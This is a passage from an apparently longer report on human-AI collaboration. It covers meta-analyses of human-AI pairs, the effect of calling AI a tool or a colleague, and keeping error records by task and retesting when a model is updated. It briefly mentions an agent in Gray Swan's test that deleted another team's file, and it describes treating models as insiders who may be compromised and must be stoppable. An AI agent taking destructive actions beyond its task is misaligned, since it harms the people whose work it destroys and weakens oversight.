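Most of those experiments involved older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) therefore repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to search, read and extract data. They found 1,955 results in 420 papers, but only 171 of those results included a score for the AI alone.

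| Comparison | 2024 analysis (95% interval) | 2026 analysis (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

Both analyses found that AI helps people on average, but the pair does worse than the better of the two alone. The second comparison is slightly biased against the pair. Even if the person, the AI and the pair were all equally good, chance would put either the person or the AI ahead in each experiment, and the pair would be compared with whichever scored higher.

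The 2024 results depended heavily on who was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

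They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, as models improve, there will be more tasks where a person's corrections do more harm than good. Goh and colleagues' trial fits this pattern, since GPT-4 alone outscored the physicians who used it.

The pattern has exceptions. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5% of questions correctly on their own, and people working with GPT-4o outscored GPT-4o alone. On questions GPT-4o couldn't solve alone, people did better with its help than without it, so they can't simply have been copying its answers.

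The experiments may also underestimate what people could achieve with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Only ten included conditions that told participants the right answer after each case. When participants saw the AI's explanations but never learned the right answers, human–AI pairs did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (0.30), but its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the papers varied feedback experimentally, so the difference may have other causes.

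### The case for the colleague description

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input. Managers rarely organize two employees this way, with both doing the whole job and one overruling the other. They usually divide the job according to what each employee does best. In the 2026 analysis, experiments that divided the work between person and AI had better results, though they may have differed in other ways too.

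The main argument for treating a model as a colleague is that people already know how to delegate by track record. They would give a contract to an associate who has handled 50 like it, but wouldn't assume she can also do a tax return.

The description may also lead people to brief a model properly. People need to tell a model, as they would a new colleague, who the client is, when the work is due and what the team has already tried. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, users often left out symptoms that the model needed. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a search engine may type four words, but would probably tell a colleague more.

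Review is also normal between colleagues, and it works best when they form their views separately. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends that research teams decide in advance who is more competent at each task, who has information the other lacks, and when to get independent judgements before discussion. It also recommends deciding when an experiment should settle a disagreement.

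A model can do part of a teammate's job. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) had 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble work on new products, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI did as well as pairs without it, and AI users reported more positive emotions. But the experiment varied who had AI, not what people called it, so the same gains might have appeared if everyone had thought of the AI as a tool.

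### The case against it

Colleagues share human limits, so people who think of a model as a colleague may expect it to struggle with the same things they do. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, a humanlike description led more participants to delegate badly.

Colleagues also remember corrections, but a model may not retain them from one conversation to the next, so someone who has corrected a model once may stop checking its work too early.

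Accountability is harder to carry over from colleagues to models. An associate knows she can lose her license for inventing a citation, but a model has no license, so its user or the company that deployed it has to answer for the mistake. LoDuca signed the filing in *Mata* because he trusted a colleague of 25 years. The court still sanctioned him, and trusting a model in the same way would not have been a better defense.

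A model's mistakes can affect everyone who uses it, whereas one colleague's mistakes affect only that person's work. Suppose a new tax rule is easy to misread, and 100 accountants each have an independent 2% chance of misreading it. On average, two will get it wrong, and the others may notice. Now suppose all 100 rely on one model, which has a 2% chance of having learned the wrong reading and repeating it every time. The average is still two, but there is now a 2% chance that all 100 are wrong and nobody in the office disagrees.

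### Does the label change how people check?

BCG's survey included an experiment on this question, in which managers all reviewed the same document containing deliberate errors. According to HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, some managers were told that an AI tool had produced the document, others that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had.

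Labeling the AI an "employee" rather than a "tool" made little difference to most managers. But about 23% worked in organizations that already listed AI agents on their org charts, and these managers caught about 16% fewer errors under the "employee" label. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, they also relied more on others to review the work and placed more of the responsibility on the AI. One manager told the researchers that when an agent named Kevin makes a mistake, staff ask why Kevin made it.

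This subgroup had fewer than 300 people divided among three labels, and results from such subgroups are more likely to be flukes than those from a whole sample. The organizations also differed in ways other than their charts. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports an 18% drop in errors caught without mentioning that the effect was concentrated in a subgroup, which makes it sound more general than it is.

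The managers checked most carefully when they thought a human had written the document. So people may check an AI employee's work less because they assume that it makes fewer mistakes than a person and that it shares the blame for them, rather than because they treat it like a human employee.

*Data for "The Teammate Trap"* (Nosratabadi, 2026) describes another test, in which 400 people screened venture capital investments with an AI presented as either a tool or a teammate. According to the study's title, the teammate description causes "social loafing", or making less effort because someone else is sharing the work.

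### Instrument, junior assistant or insider

Each way of describing a model encourages some useful habits and some mistaken expectations:

| Description | Useful habit | Mistaken expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Test it before use and take responsibility for the result | It will be equally accurate on every task |
| Junior assistant | Review the work before it goes out | Its errors will be in the difficult parts, and it will learn from corrections |
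| Colleague | Delegate by track record and give a full briefing | It remembers, and it shares responsibility |
| Insider who may err or be compromised | Limit its access and keep a way to stop it | Work within its permissions is safe to accept |

Wiles, a researcher on the BCG experiment, defends the instrument view with a comparison that HRD quotes. People who make a mistake in a spreadsheet blame themselves, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might start to think Steve had made the mistake.

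A tool can be easy to use without resembling a person. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at everything else. People rely on it without hesitation because they know what it can do.

In an experiment by Anthis and colleagues, 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Failures on simple diagrams didn't lower bids significantly more than failures on complex ones (23 cents against 25). Dreyfuss and Raux had found that people lose more confidence when an AI fails at something easy. The findings may differ because Anthis and colleagues showed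 participants all ten results and a summary, which made the pattern easier to see.

Participants also adjusted their bids too little for the track record. Someone who expects to succeed 90% of the time should pay up to 45 cents for a chance at 50 cents. Participants who had seen one failure in ten bid 27 cents on average, and those who had seen five bid 21. Some of this caution was reasonable, since participants had to write their own prompts and might write them badly. But the error rate was 40 percentage points higher for the second group, which should have lowered the average bid by about 20 cents, and it was only 6 cents lower.

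Treating a model as a junior assistant encourages people to review its work, but can lead them to check the wrong parts. A partner reviewing a junior lawyer's memo usually concentrates on the difficult argument and skims the arithmetic. A model may get the argument right but a figure from a scanned chart wrong.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has instead argued that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might err or be compromised, The Next Web reported in October 2026 in *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*. He also wants an authorized person to always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. This approach suits agents, which can do damage before anyone reads their output. The agent in Gray Swan's test that deleted another team's file could not have done so without permission to delete. But access limits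 don't help a lawyer decide whether a quotation is accurate.

Teams can delegate to a model as they would to a colleague, restrict its access as they would an insider's, and still call it a tool so that everyone knows who is responsible.

### Keeping a record of competence by task

People can easily judge a colleague's track record before delegating work, because they work with the same person for years and remember the embarrassing mistakes. With a model, one person's experience is often too limited. If a model misreads 5% of invoices, someone who has checked ten has a 60% chance of having seen no errors. If 20 people check ten each and pool their results, they can expect to find about ten errors in 200 invoices. Pooling works because they all use the same model, but this also spreads the model's errors widely.

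The invented figures below show what a law firm's record might look like. The fourth column shows how high the true error rate could plausibly be, given the number of outputs checked (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval).

| Task | Checked | Wrong | Could be as high as | Staff error rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing witness statements | 200 | 2 (1%) | 3% | 4% | Model drafts, staff check a sample |
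| Finding relevant cases | 150 | 9 (6%) | 10% | 5% | Model searches, a lawyer reads every case |
| Calculating filing deadlines | 60 | 0 | 5% | 1% | Staff check every one |
| Reading figures from scanned charts | 60 | 12 (20%) | 30% | 2% | Staff do it |

The model has made no mistakes in 60 deadline results, but that is too few to trust it with deadlines, because missing one can end a case. It has made mistakes in summaries, but is probably still better at them than the staff. The record should include the staff's error rate too, because the meta-analyses suggest that the best arrangement depends on whether the staff or the model is better at the task. Where the model is clearly better, staff should check its work against the source instead of overruling it on instinct.

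The outputs should be a random sample. Each entry should also record the model's version, its reasoning setting, whether it could search the web, and how serious the errors were. Without a record of severity, two misspelled names would look the same as two reversed statements of guilt.

The record should also separate work the model did alone from work that someone guided. Chu and Huang (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* that success with guidance is limited evidence that a partner can work independently. If a lawyer had to correct the prompt three times before the model found the right cases, the entry is evidence of what she and the model can do together, but not of how the model would perform with a trainee or as an agent running overnight.

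Not every task needs a precise estimate of the model's error rate. Chu and Huang tested how seven models chose between relying on an imperfect partner and checking its work, in simulated scenarios with known costs. Six of the seven regularly paid for tests that cost more than they were worth, and many of those tests could not have changed the next decision. A law firm could make the same mistake by spending a week measuring whether a model's error rate is 5% or 6% when a lawyer will read every cited case either way.

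Staff should see the results, too. Walsh reports in *3 ways to use AI* that Kellogg, who worked on the study of the 244 consultants, recommends letting new employees experiment with AI and giving them feedback on where it works and where it doesn't. Berger and colleagues' results give this advice some support.

### Starting again when the model changes

A new version of a model can improve on most tasks and get worse at one. In one of Chu and Huang's scenarios, a software update changes a partner's performance on only one kind of job, so its results on other jobs give no information about that one. An update that improves case research may leave chart reading unchanged or make deadline calculations worse. After an update, the old record is still a reasonable basis for a first guess, but it no longer justifies relaxed checks.

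Teams can save time by keeping old cases with known answers and running the new model on them. They should include cases the old model got right, because testing only its failures can make an upgrade look better than it is. Suppose the old model got 12 of 200 saved cases wrong, and the new one gets 9 of those 12 right but 8 of the other 188 wrong. The new model makes 11 errors in total, only one fewer than the old model, and a team that tested only the 12 old failures would miss the 8 new errors.

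The saved cases can also become less useful over time, because a new model may have seen published ones in training and the firm's work changes, so every retest should include some new cases. If there isn't time to retest everything, the team should start with the tasks where an error would do the most harm. For this firm, those are the filing deadlines, even though the old model never got one wrong.
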